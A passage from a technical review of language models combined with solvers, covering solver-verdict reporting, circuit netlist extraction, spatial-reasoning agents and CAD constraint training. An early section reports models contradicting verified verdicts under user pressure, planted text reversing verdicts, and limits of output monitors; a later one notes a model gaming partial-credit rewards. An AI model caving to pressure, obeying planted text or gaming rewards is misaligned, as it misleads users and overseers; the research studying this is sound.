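*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about program code, instead compares the original and the translation clause by clause, checking whether each clause in either one has a counterpart in the other.

### What a certificate covers

The opposite end of the process has received less attention. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, describe the whole process as a chain:

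question → formula → verdict with certificate → answer

The first and last arrows are the translation and reporting steps. Between them, the solver decides whether the formula is satisfiable and returns its verdict with a certificate, which a separate checker can verify without relying on the solver.

For a satisfiable formula, the certificate can be a list of values for the variables, and the checker only has to substitute them into the formula. For an unsatisfiable one, it can be a proof. If the formula is small, the checker can also try every combination. For example, "(x or y) and not x and not y" has four combinations of true and false, and none satisfies it. Huang and Deng used formulas with eight or ten variables, which have at most 1,024 combinations.

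A valid certificate shows that the solver's verdict is correct for the formula. It doesn't show that the formula matches the contract or that the agent reports the verdict accurately to the user.

A model can repeat the solver's verdict correctly and still tell the user the opposite of what it implies, because "unsatisfiable" often means "yes". In Huang and Deng's prompts, the formula describes a system violating a desired property, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, the property holds.

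### How well models report a verdict

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. With a neutral prompt, four reported every verdict faithfully, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases. Llama's chance of reporting correctly, r in the break-even rule, was therefore about 0.98. The figures for contracts and statutes suggest that translation causes far more errors than reporting under these conditions.

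In another experiment, the user said they had worked through the problem by hand and were fairly sure of the opposite result, then asked the model to check again. Llama contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of cases, Qwen 2.5 14B in 23%, Gemma 3 12B in 17%, and gpt-oss-20b in none. DeepSeek-R1 8B tried to solve the formula itself and ran out of time.

Each of these rates comes from only 40 trials, so even gpt-oss-20b could have a true error rate of several per cent. Larger models may resist such pressure better, but Huang and Deng didn't test any. Text planted in the formula or in a note beside it can also lead a model to reverse a verified verdict. Warnings in the prompt make this less common but don't eliminate it.

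### Computing the answer from the verdict

The remedy is to have an ordinary program produce the conclusion. In Huang and Deng's experiments, "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, and "satisfiable" means that it doesn't. For contracts, a program can look up the label in the table of four results above. The model can still write an explanation, but it no longer decides the conclusion. This raises r to 1 for the conclusion, as long as the program applies the right rule.

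A developer could instead let the model write the conclusion and use a monitor to check it. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every reversed conclusion without false alarms only if it can compute the correct conclusion from the verdict. But a program that can do this can also print the conclusion directly. A simpler monitor that only checks whether the model repeated the verdict correctly will miss answers such as "the formula is unsatisfiable, so the property does not hold".

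The remedy is available only when the solver's verdict determines the answer. A user who asks whether a clause forbids using information for other purposes can get a computed label. If they ask whether they should sign the agreement, the label is only one consideration, and the model has to write the answer. The model also has to write any plain-language explanation of a neutral result. The solver may provide a counterexample, such as the accounts handed over for a tax audit, but only as values for the variables in the formula, which the model has to put into words.

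## Tracing the wires in circuit diagrams with connected-component labelling

An ordinary program can do part of the translation for a circuit diagram. Two parts are connected if an unbroken line joins them, and the program can find such lines from the pixels alone. With a contract, the model has to do the whole translation itself, because no ordinary program can work out what a clause means.

### Labelling a small image

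Connected-component labelling divides a black-and-white image into regions of touching black pixels and gives each region a number. (The "components" in the name are these regions, not electronic components.) A common version scans the image row by row, from left to right, and checks two neighbours of each black pixel, the one above and the one to the left:

- If neither is black, the pixel gets a new label.
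- If one is black, or both are black with the same label, the pixel gets that label.
- If both are black with different labels, the pixel gets the smaller one, and the program records that the two labels belong to the same region.

A second pass then replaces the labels that turned out to be duplicates. Here, `#` stands for black and `.` for white:

```
Image     First pass   Second pass
#.#.#     1.2.3        1.1.3
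#.#.#     1.2.3        1.1.3
###.#     111.3        111.3
```

After two rows, the image seems to contain three regions. In the third row, labels 1 and 2 meet at the third pixel, so the U shape on the left is one region. The line on the right never touches it and keeps its own label.

In a circuit, everything in one region of wire is electrically connected. This only works if the drawing follows the same rule, and circuit diagrams break it regularly. Wires often cross without being connected, and a dot usually marks the places where they do connect. The algorithm ignores this convention:

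```
Crossing   Labels       Gap        Labels
..#..      ..1..        ###.###    111.222
..#..      ..1..
#####      11111
..#..      ..1..
..#..      ..1..
```

Connected-component labelling gives no warning of either error shown here. On the left, the horizontal and vertical wires get the same label, although no dot joins them, so a circuit built from this result would have a short circuit. On the right, a single white pixel, perhaps from a poor scan, splits one wire into two.

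In these examples, two pixels are connected only if they share an edge. This rule would split a diagonal wire one pixel thick into single pixels, so a program for diagrams with diagonal wires also has to connect pixels that touch at a corner. Under either rule, labelling finds only which pixels belong together, and measuring distances and directions takes other programs.

### From a drawing to a netlist

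Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SINA*, use connected-component labelling to convert pictures of circuits into netlists. A netlist is a text file that lists the parts of a circuit and their connections, so that a simulator can calculate how the circuit behaves. This one describes a 9-volt source and two resistors:

```
V1 in 0 9
R1 in out 1k
R2 out 0 2k
```

Each line gives a part's name, the two points it connects and its value. For example, R1 is a 1,000-ohm resistor that connects `in` and `out`. The point `0` is the ground.

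SINA produces such a file in four stages:

1. **Detecting parts.** A neural network called YOLOv11, trained on more than 700 annotated diagrams, draws a box around each part and gives its type. GPT-4o separately lists the parts it finds in the image, and SINA flags any disagreement for the user.
2. **Tracing wires.** SINA erases the contents of the boxes, so that only the wires remain, and labels the regions. It discards regions that touch fewer than two parts, such as loose ends, and merges regions that are electrically the same, such as several ground connections. Wherever a region meets the edge of a box, SINA records a connection.
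3. **Reading text.** A text-recognition program reads names such as R1 and values such as 10 kΩ, and SINA matches them to nearby parts.
4. **Writing the netlist.** GPT-4o receives the text, the recorded connections and the original image. It assigns the names and values to the parts and writes the file.

A vision-language model therefore checks the list of parts and writes the final result, but it doesn't trace the wires.

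The tracing depends heavily on the first stage. If the detector misses a resistor, SINA doesn't erase its symbol. A resistor drawn as a zigzag is an unbroken line, so the labelling would treat it as wire and merge the two points that the resistor should separate. A misplaced box can erase part of a wire or leave part of a symbol behind.

In a test on 75 diagrams with more than 1,000 parts in total, the detector found 99% of the parts, and 93% of its detections were correct. With about 13 parts per diagram and a 1% chance of missing each one, the detector would miss at least one part in about one diagram in eight, if the misses are independent. Some of these mistakes should show up when SINA compares the detector's list with GPT-4o's.

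SINA uses a separate process for circuit boards, where parts are often rectangles with many pins. In a test with about 3,300 pins, it found 97.1% of them, and 93.6% of the pins it reported were real. Aldowaish and colleagues don't report how many complete netlists for circuit boards were correct.

### Two edited images for every crossing

To avoid merging wires that cross without connecting, SINA first removes the parts and connection dots and breaks the remaining wires into line segments. It uses the segments' endpoints to calculate which ones intersect. It checks only perpendicular pairs, because wires in circuit diagrams usually cross at right angles.

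Suppose a horizontal wire from A to B crosses a vertical wire from C to D. SINA makes two copies of the diagram and erases the crossing point in both. In the first copy, it redraws the horizontal wire, leaves the vertical one cut, and marks each of the cut wire's endpoints with an artificial part. In the second copy, it does the opposite. It then runs the labelling on each copy separately. The first copy shows that A and B are connected, the second shows that C and D are, and the markers let SINA combine the two results without connecting the wires to each other.

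In a separate test, SINA detected 87% of crossings and reported no false ones, which is useful because cutting a real junction would break a connection. But a missed crossing merges two wires, and many diagrams have several crossings. If SINA detects each crossing with a probability of 0.87 and the misses are independent, it finds all the crossings in a five-crossing diagram only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The test included diagonal wires, so the restriction to perpendicular pairs may explain some of the misses.

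### How many netlists were right

Aldowaish and colleagues compared SINA with Masala-CHAI, an earlier open-source system that also uses a vision-language model to produce netlists. They chose 40 diagrams that both systems could process. Masala-CHAI can't handle wire crossings, so none of the diagrams contained any.

| Measure | SINA | Masala-CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Names and values read correctly | 97.55% | 95.09% |
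| Detection of parts (F1 score) | 99.7% | 62.4% |
| Circuit structure | 99.4% | 59.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.67% | 35.5% |

The F1 score combines the share of parts found with the share of detections that were correct. The structure score averages the share of correct connections and the similarity of the whole structure.

The overall accuracy is the product of the other three numbers, 0.9755 × 0.997 × 0.994, not the share of correct netlists. The two can differ considerably. For example, if 40 circuits have 20 connections each, and five circuits each contain one wrong connection, then 795 of 800 connections (99.4%) are right, but only 35 of 40 circuits (87.5%) are.

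The overall accuracy also doesn't show how well SINA handles crossings. In a shorter paper from January 2026, Aldowaish and colleagues describe a version of SINA without a crossing stage that reached 96.47%. This appears to be the same comparison, since Masala-CHAI's scores are identical in both papers.

Simulating the netlists gives a better idea of how many a user could rely on. Aldowaish and colleagues had SINA process 40 circuits (they don't say whether these are the same ones) and simulated its netlists alongside ones they had written by hand. Of SINA's netlists, 39 ran without an error, 37 had the correct structure, and 36 also produced the correct output to within 5%. The last figure is 90% of the circuits, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77% to 96%.

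Only one of the four failures produced an error message. The other three netlists ran normally but described the wrong circuit, so a successful simulation is weak evidence that the netlist matches the drawing.

In one of these three, SINA had traced every wire correctly but swapped the resistors R1 and R2. The same swap in the three-line netlist above would change the voltage at `out` from 9 × 2,000 / (1,000 + 2,000) = 6 volts to 9 × 1,000 / 3,000 = 3 volts. The circuit would keep the same shape, with two resistors in a row between the source and the ground.

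Aldowaish and colleagues check the structure by testing whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their elements (graph isomorphism). This makes sense for judging the wiring, because it doesn't matter whether a connection point is called `out` or `node3`, but the test can't detect swapped names. The mistake must have happened when SINA matched the text to the parts or when GPT-4o assigned the names, so a better tracing algorithm would not have prevented it.

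### Why the gap to Masala-CHAI is hard to interpret

It is unclear how much of the gap between 96.67% and 35.5% comes from connected-component labelling, because the two systems also use different detectors, training data and prompts, and Aldowaish and colleagues report no experiment that removes only the labelling (an ablation).

Masala-CHAI's detector is probably a large part of the explanation. In *AnalogMaster*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on their own images and found that it recognised 24.7% of capacitors and 1.7% of ground symbols. A system can't correctly connect a part it has missed, so a weak detector lowers both the detection score and the structure score. With SINA's detector, Masala-CHAI might have done much better on both.

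Aldowaish and colleagues also didn't test a vision-language model on its own, so their results give a rough success rate for delegation but no value for d, the unaided model's accuracy in the break-even rule. Other studies have measured how well models follow connections without tools, though mostly in mazes.

### Following connections without a tool

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 300 pictures of mazes with several marked points. The models were asked which points could be reached from a target, and some questions also asked what would happen if a wall were added or removed. An answer counted only if the whole list was correct. GPT-6 Astra got 70.7% right, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.7%. The other ten scored below 9%. Random answers would score 4.3%. On the easier half of the mazes, GPT-6 Astra did as well as the human participants.

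Connected-component labelling would answer the basic version of the question directly, because two points are connected exactly when they lie in the same region of open floor.

In another task, the models had to rotate pieces of pipe until all were connected to a source. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 54.7% of cases, and no other model exceeded 11%. Ge and colleagues classified a sample of failures by two of the weaker models, and 90% of those on the pipe task came from misreading the picture, for example by mistaking where a pipe ended.

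Training doesn't easily fix this, at least in a small model. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on several of their tasks. Its accuracy on questions about knots rose from 11.2% to 79.6%, but its accuracy on mazes started at 9.2% and never exceeded 14.1%. They suggest that a model can learn visual patterns that recur across pictures more easily than it can learn to follow a connection across a whole picture.

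*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models pictures of 100 mazes and asked for the exact shortest path through each, or a statement that no path exists. The prompt prohibited tools. The paper repeated the test on two of the models with a correct text version of each maze instead of the picture.

| Model | Solved from picture | Right about whether a path exists (picture) | Solved from text |
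|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 74% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 70% | 80% |

The task in the middle column is the most similar to checking whether two parts of a circuit are connected. The Claude models' scores on it are less impressive than they look, because a path existed in 72 of the 100 mazes and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 72%.

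The last column shows that the Claude models failed mostly because they misread the picture. Once they had the right grid, they could usually find the path. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had reasoning switched on for the text version but not for the picture. This is unlikely to explain its gain, because even with reasoning on, it solved only 2% of the mazes from pictures.

According to Rodríguez Salgado, the models copied the picture into a text grid and then searched that grid step by step, even when prompted not to. Claude Opus 4.6 described an 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10 and a 9 × 9 maze as 11 × 11, then searched those incorrect grids for a path. SINA also translates the image first and then applies an exact procedure, but these models carry out both steps in text.

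The approach takes more computation as the mazes grow. GPT-5.5 solved four of ten mazes of 20 × 20 cells, and three of those four had no path. Two of the six failures hit the limit of 8,192 output tokens, so a larger limit might have helped somewhat. A program can label an image of this size almost instantly.

Longer reasoning helps more with the search than with reading the picture. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15% of the 100 mazes, but it solved all eight of the nearly empty ones, which suggests that it could read the grid.

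Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on a wider range of tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved results on visual perception far less than on text.

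The test covers perception in general rather than wiring, and it was developed from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Its findings on consistency are still relevant to circuits, where a single wrong connection can ruin the result. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of a question.

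The best score in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) was lower. GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. However, Su, Lin and colleagues removed questions that models found too easy, so the score is better evidence of where models still fail than of how often they do.

### Vision models and a parser on the same diagrams

*VLM-CAD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares four vision-language models with Image2Net, a specialised program, on 122 circuit diagrams with a lot of visual noise. Like SINA, Image2Net detects parts with a neural network, but it traces wires by finding their corners and following the lines between them instead of labelling regions. The comparison therefore tests tracing by a program in general, not connected-component labelling specifically.

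The score for connections is 1 / log₁₀(10 + K), where K measures how many changes would turn the predicted network into the correct one. A perfect network has K = 0 and scores 1. Image2Net averaged 0.81, clearly better than the 0.66 of the best vision model, Gemini 3 Flash, but its connections were still often wrong. For a single diagram, a score of 0.81 would correspond to about 7 changes and 0.66 to about 23.

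The vision models often mistook a crossing for a junction, as plain connected-component labelling always does. They also miscounted transistors drawn side by side.

The ranking changed when the task was to name the type of circuit. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 95.9% of diagrams and Image2Net for 68.9%, although the other three vision models did worse than Image2Net. Pan and colleagues therefore used Image2Net to work out the connections and a vision-language model to interpret the circuit.

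They also tested a system that chooses the sizes of transistors and other parts, with and without Image2Net's output. All versions received a correct netlist as text. On one amplifier, the system did best with Image2Net's annotated diagram and description, and did worse with the plain diagram than with no diagram. On a second, easier amplifier, all three versions met the requirements. With only two circuits and five runs per version, this is weak evidence that a diagram the model can't read properly may worsen results.

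The vision models in this comparison are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than the others on mazes. That model might narrow or close the gap to Image2Net.

### Giving the model coloured wires

In SINA, the program determines the connections. AnalogMaster, by Qin and colleagues, instead uses labelling to make the image easier for the model to read. It detects the parts, removes them and the text, labels the remaining regions and draws each region in its own colour. A vision-language model then writes three netlists, one from the original image, one from the coloured version and one from both. A language model compares the three and combines them into one.

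This lets the model correct the program's mistakes. For example, if two crossing wires have the same colour, the model may notice that the original image has no dot joining them. Qin and colleagues describe no separate step for crossings, so AnalogMaster depends on the model to catch such errors. But the model can also reject colours that were right.

Qin and colleagues tested AnalogMaster and Masala-CHAI on 15 circuits, with 15 attempts at each. A netlist counted only if its structure and format were completely correct.

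| Model | AnalogMaster | Masala-CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 60.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.2% | 8.9% |

Masala-CHAI's results here are far below the 35.5% that Aldowaish and colleagues report for it. The two evaluations used different circuits and probably different models. They also used different measures, one of which is a product of averages and so gives credit for netlists that are only partly right.

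Results also varied widely between circuits, which the averages don't show. With Qwen-VL-Max, AnalogMaster succeeded every time on five of the simpler circuits, but only once in 15 attempts on each of the three hardest.

A better model helped considerably. With GPT-5, AnalogMaster completed the whole design process, from image to physical layout, in 92.0% of attempts. (The abstract gives 92.9%, but the results for the individual circuits average 92.0%.) A complete design requires a correct netlist, so GPT-5 must have produced a correct netlist at least that often.

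Qin and colleagues argue that combining three netlists works at least as well as three attempts with the same image. They assume that the three versions fail independently and that the language model recognises the right answer whenever one of the versions could have produced it. But several attempts by one model can share a mistake, as with repeated drafts of a logic program. Qin and colleagues report that the weaker models sometimes made the same mistake in all three versions, such as confusing two types of transistor.

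Unlike Aldowaish and colleagues, Qin and colleagues ran ablations, using Qwen-VL-Max and the whole design process. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 39.6% without the instruction to work step by step, to 32.0% when the worked example had no image, and to 29.3% without the final comparison of the three netlists. None of these ablations removed the coloured regions. The system already produces data that could show whether the colouring helps, because it generates one netlist from the original image alone and another from the coloured image alone, but Qin and colleagues don't report how often each was correct.

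## Computing the geometry of rooms and CAD drawings

To answer "Sitting on the sofa, where is the table?", a program needs the positions of the sofa and the table and the direction the sofa faces. It then has to calculate the table's direction from the point of view of someone sitting there, which may be very different from the camera's. Information about which pixels are connected doesn't answer the question, because the question is about direction.

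### Choosing the point of view first

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a question of this kind, about two photos of a room, to introduce a two-stage agent in *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning*. In the first stage, a vision-language model writes down a quantity to measure, here the table's position relative to the sofa, and a reference frame, the coordinate system that defines words such as "left" and "in front". In the second stage, the model calls tools to locate the objects and writes Python code for the final calculation. The prompt includes an instruction to keep to the chosen frame.

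The frame of reference can come from an object, a camera or a line between two objects. People on a sofa look the way the sofa faces, so that direction is "forward". People washing their hands face the sink, so "forward" is opposite to the way the sink faces. If a wine glass is described as north of a book, north is the direction from the book to the glass. Choosing a frame takes everyday knowledge but no measurement, so the task suits a language model.

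### Changing coordinates

Suppose the tools have produced a floor plan in metres, with the camera at (0, 0). The first coordinate measures how far a point is to the camera's right, and the second how far it is in front of the camera. The sofa is at (3, 4) and the table is at (0.8, 3.6). The sofa faces direction f = (−0.8, −0.6), an arrow of length 1 that points to the camera's left and back towards it.

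The arrow from the sofa to the table is d = (0.8 − 3, 3.6 − 4) = (−2.2, −0.4). For anyone facing in a direction (a, b), the direction to their right is (b, −a), which here gives r = (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results shows how far d reaches in each direction:

- forward: (−2.2)(−0.8) + (−0.4)(−0.6) = 2
- right: (−2.2)(−0.6) + (−0.4)(0.8) = 1

The table is therefore two metres in front of the person on the sofa and one metre to their right. If the model had kept the camera's frame, it would have read the two minus signs in d as "left" and "back". For a similar question, code in the supplement to *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* calculates the same two quantities and uses only their signs to choose between "front right", "back right", "front left" and "back left".

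### Exact arithmetic with estimated positions

Python does this calculation exactly, apart from rounding, but its inputs are estimates from neural networks, which can be wrong even when the networks are deterministic. VGGT estimates the 3D positions of the cameras and of the points in the photos. SAM-2 outlines each object, and Orient Anything estimates which way it faces. For questions about distances in metres, MoGe-2 estimates the scale.

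In the example, the table lies about 27 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If Orient Anything estimates the sofa's orientation 30 degrees too far to the right, f becomes about (−0.99, −0.12), and the same calculation puts the table 13 centimetres to the left. The answer changes to "front left" without an error message. The table's position would have to be wrong by at least a metre to change the answer.

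### How much the agent gains

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on five sets of questions about pictures, mainly with the model Qwen3-VL-Thinking:

| Test | Qwen3-VL without tools | Qwen3-VL in the agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI-Bench | 32.6% | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| MindCube-tiny | 47.3% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| OmniSpatial (two categories) | 51.0% | 65.1% | 55.8% |
| SPBench | 54.1% | 61.8% | 56.3% |
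| CV-Bench | 86.8% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Average | 54.4% | 65.1% | 58.5% |

The abstract reports a gain of about 27% over earlier methods. This gain is relative, since the best specially trained model averaged 51.2%, 13.9 percentage points below the agent.

The agent did not improve accuracy on CV-Bench, which has many simpler questions about counting and depth. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.8% on CV-Bench's three-dimensional questions, and from 87.0% to 82.0% on MindCube's rotation questions. This fits the break-even rule, since the unaided model was already right most of the time. All the models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need the agent less.

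Further experiments on MMSI-Bench, where guessing would score 25%, separate the effects of the tools and the two written constraints:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 32.6% |
| No tools, frame and quantity written down | 33.5% |
| Tools only | 40.1% |
| Tools, with a reminder to consider the frame and quantity | 41.9% |
| Tools, only the quantity written down | 41.0% |
| Tools, only the frame written down | 46.4% |
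| Tools, both written down | 47.6% |
| Tools, both written down by a person | 49.5% |

Writing down the frame and the quantity raised the score by less than one point without tools and by 7.5 points with them. Most of the gain with tools came from the frame. Even with the right point of view, a model can't reliably calculate the direction in text. Tools make the calculation precise, but the model may still get the wrong direction if it uses the wrong point of view. The results were stable, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten runs, but the agent took 104 seconds per question, compared with 35 for the model alone.

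### Where the agent fails

Chen and colleagues attribute 30% of the agent's failures to the first stage. In one example, the model interpreted "down" in a view from above as the camera's downward direction instead of the direction of gravity. Another 25% came from the Python code, often because it left out a change of coordinates. The neural networks caused 24%, mostly by misjudging an object's orientation or the layout of the scene. The other 21% included wrong values passed between tools and runs that hit the limit of 15 turns.

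So at least 55% of the failures came from the model's own translation of the question, first into a frame and then into code.

The 30% is a share of failures, not of all questions, so it doesn't show that the model gets the first stage right about 70% of the time, as the paper infers. If the failures are typical of MMSI-Bench, where the agent got 52.4% of the questions wrong, first-stage errors account for failures on only about 16% of all questions. Correcting those errors should still have raised accuracy a lot, but frames and quantities written by a person raised it by only 1.9 points. Many of these questions would probably have failed at a later step anyway.

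Information can also get lost between the model and a tool. One question included the fact that the photographer had turned 60 degrees between shots, which determines the order of the cameras. VGGT accepts only images, so it couldn't use this fact, and it put the cameras in the wrong order.

### A drawing as a set of equations

Tools can only estimate where the objects in a photo are, but in computer-aided design (CAD), a program can calculate positions from the designer's requirements. Most CAD models of mechanical parts start from sketches, which are flat drawings made of points, lines and circles. The CAD program turns these into solid shapes, for example by extruding them (pulling a flat outline into a block).

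A geometric constraint solver treats the coordinates in a sketch as unknowns and the designer's constraints as equations. A rectangle with corners A, B, C and D, counted anticlockwise from the bottom left, has eight unknowns, because each corner has an x and a y coordinate:

| Constraint | Equation |
|---|---|
| The bottom edge is horizontal | y_A = y_B |
| The top edge is horizontal | y_D = y_C |
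| The left edge is vertical | x_A = x_D |
| The right edge is vertical | x_B = x_C |
| Corner A is at the origin | x_A = 0 and y_A = 0 |
| The width is 60 mm | x_B − x_A = 60 |
| The height is 40 mm | y_D − y_A = 40 |

These eight equations have exactly one solution, with B at (60, 0), C at (60, 40) and D at (0, 40), so the sketch is fully constrained. Without the last equation, the sketch is under-constrained because the top edge can still slide up and down.

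A ninth equation makes the sketch over-constrained. If it sets the length of the top edge to 60 mm, the sketch still has a solution, because that length already follows from the other eight equations. A length of 70 mm would contradict them and leave no solution.

Counting equations cannot distinguish these cases. If the designer replaces the height with the length of the top edge, there are still eight equations, but one is redundant and nothing fixes the height.

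Many constraints are harder to solve than these. If the designer specifies the distance between A and B instead of a difference in x, the equation becomes (x_B − x_A)² + (y_B − y_A)² = 60², and B can be at x = 60 or x = −60. Solvers handle such equations numerically, usually starting from the current drawing, so they tend to find a solution close to it.

In *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design*, Jones, Hähnlein and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should write constraints and leave the coordinates to a solver. In one of their examples, a model draws a telephone handset with an arc that doesn't meet the neighbouring rectangle. The solver can close the gap if given one constraint that joins the end of the arc to the corner of the rectangle. But they note that it is hard to add exactly the right number of constraints.

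### Training a model on solver feedback

Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Autodesk, which makes the CAD program Fusion, trained a model to constrain sketches better. In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, they started with Vitruvion, a specialised neural network that generates constraints for the points and curves of a sketch. The training data were 2.8 million sketches by users of another CAD program. Only about 8% of the sketches in the original collection were fully constrained, so a model that imitates them will leave most sketches under-constrained too.

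The researchers first fine-tuned the network on sketches without such faults. They then used reinforcement learning, with Fusion's solver checking each set of constraints the network generated. The reward was higher the more points and curves were fully constrained. The network lost points if the sketch was over-constrained or had no solution, or if the solver had to distort the drawing to satisfy the constraints. The table includes two of the reinforcement learning methods they tried, ReMax and RLOO:

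| Version | Fully constrained | Over-constrained | No solution | Not distorted | Meets all four requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.9% | 16.8% | 3.1% | 92.2% | 8.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 34.2% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| ReMax | 79.8% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| RLOO | 93.1% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

The study's main result is that 93% of sketches were fully constrained. The 83.6% in the last column is a better measure of what a designer needs, but it is still somewhat too high because the test for distortion is coarse. The test divides the drawing into a grid with four cells along each side and counts a sketch as distorted only if something moves into another cell. Casey and colleagues found visibly distorted sketches that passed. All the sketches were also fairly small, with at most 16 points and curves.

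The distortion test matters because a solver can satisfy the equations by changing the drawing. ReMax left fewer sketches over-constrained than RLOO did, but almost a quarter of its sketches were distorted in this way.

After training on the solver's feedback, the network still generates only constraints, and Fusion's solver calculates the coordinates. Training mainly improved the translation step, so the first attempt is usually good. With eight attempts per sketch, the RLOO version met all four requirements at least once for 85.0% of sketches, hardly more than with one attempt.

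### Solvable drawings and intended ones

A fully constrained sketch can still behave in a way the designer didn't want. Suppose the rectangle is a metal plate with a hole in the middle, at (30, 20). One set of constraints puts the hole 30 mm from the left edge and 20 mm from the bottom. Another puts it halfway between opposite edges. Both sets fully constrain the sketch and produce the same drawing.

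The difference appears when somebody changes the width from 60 to 80 mm. With the first set, the hole stays at 30 mm and is now 10 mm off centre. With the second, it moves to 40 mm. Either could be right, since the hole might have to stay in the middle or line up with a bolt at a fixed distance from the edge, and the solver cannot determine which. Engineers use the term "design intent" for how a design is expected to behave when it is changed, and Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's feedback is only a proxy for it.

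Several agents from 2026 build whole parts with FreeCAD and use its error messages. In *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reconstructs parts from a single picture. The model draws the sketches, and an ordinary program then looks for likely constraints, such as joining two line ends that almost touch. FreeCAD's solver tests these constraints one by one and rejects any that would over-constrain the sketch. If two conflict, the one tested first stays, even if the designer would have preferred the other.

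All 100 test parts opened in FreeCAD without errors, but their shapes often differed greatly from the originals. On average, the reconstructed and original parts overlapped in only 47% of the volume they covered together. Two identical boxes overlap by 50% on this measure when one is shifted by a third of its length.

Cheng and colleagues also removed the constraints that tie a sketch to the edges of the existing part. This barely changed the shapes: the average overlap fell from 47.3% to 47.0%, and all the files still opened without errors. But when the researchers made every extrusion 10% deeper, the full system still produced 100 parts without errors, while the version without these constraints produced 89. Looking at the finished shape, or checking that FreeCAD accepts it, would not have revealed the problem.

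*Embodied CAD* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assembles machines from many parts. The language model picks the next type of operation, such as placing a guide post, and an ordinary program works out which post comes next and where it goes. FreeCAD then carries out the operation or returns an error, and after an error the agent can try again. In the hardest tests, 98.7% of a trained model's choices were valid, but only 76.6% matched the expected next step exactly. Some of the other choices may have been acceptable alternatives, but others were mistakes, such as bevelling an edge before making all the cuts or confusing a part's coordinates with those of the whole machine.

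Liu and colleagues tried to improve another version of the model with rewards that depended partly on whether FreeCAD accepted an operation. That version's accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.2%. In 68% of cases, the training program skipped the update, mainly because the candidate operations had all earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues call solver feedback "necessary but not sufficient".

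*ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check against the user's request. A language model first turns the request into a list of features, dimensions and constraints. After building the part, the system compares it with this list and repairs any differences. 99.8% of its parts were valid, and the overlap was 87.5%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a written request can state dimensions that a single picture doesn't show. The check can't catch a mistake in the list itself. If the model misunderstands where a hole should go, the part will match the list and still be wrong.

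### Should the model learn the geometry itself?

Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing Geometric Law* against leaving the geometry to a solver. In their view, a model that only translates problems into a solver's language never learns how shapes fit together, and is prone to fail when a task needs a constraint that the language lacks. Some geometry programs, for example, can't express that one line is longer than another.

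The small model Qwen3-8B was trained to produce the coordinates itself. It reads a description of a figure and writes a Python program that outputs the position of every point and the radius of every circle. The solver PyGeoX, which the model can't call, then measures how far the figure violates each constraint. The model receives a reward based on these amounts, called residuals.

The choice of reward strongly affects how a nearly correct drawing scores. Suppose the model draws the rectangle described above but puts corner D at (0, 45) instead of (0, 40), so the top edge is no longer horizontal and the left edge is too long. If each residual is the difference between the two sides of its equation, two of the eight residuals are 5 and the rest are 0. One obvious reward adds the squares of the residuals and shrinks as the total grows. With the formula Cabral and colleagues tested, it would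 be e^(−50/10), or about 0.007 out of 1, almost the same as for a completely wrong figure. Their own reward scores each constraint separately and averages the scores, which gives 0.75.

With partial credit as the only reward, however, the model's success rate on the hardest problems fell from 18% to 9%, because it could score well without ever finishing a figure. The final version therefore adds a bonus for satisfying every constraint. It also penalizes degenerate figures, such as one with all its points in the same place, which can satisfy many constraints without being useful.

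| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 55% | 37% | 18% | 57% |
| Reward only for complete solutions | 63% | 51% | 35% | 59% |
| Squared residuals, with bonus and penalty | 59% | 47% | 18% | 60% |
| Separate scores, with bonus and penalty | 62% | 50% | 41% | 66% |
| Strongest commercial model on hard problems, untrained on this task | 61% | 49% | 51% | 81% |

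Training on residuals clearly helped with the hard problems. Its advantage over a reward for complete solutions is less certain, because the difference is six of the 100 hard problems and about six of the 86 human-written ones, and Cabral and colleagues trained each version only once.

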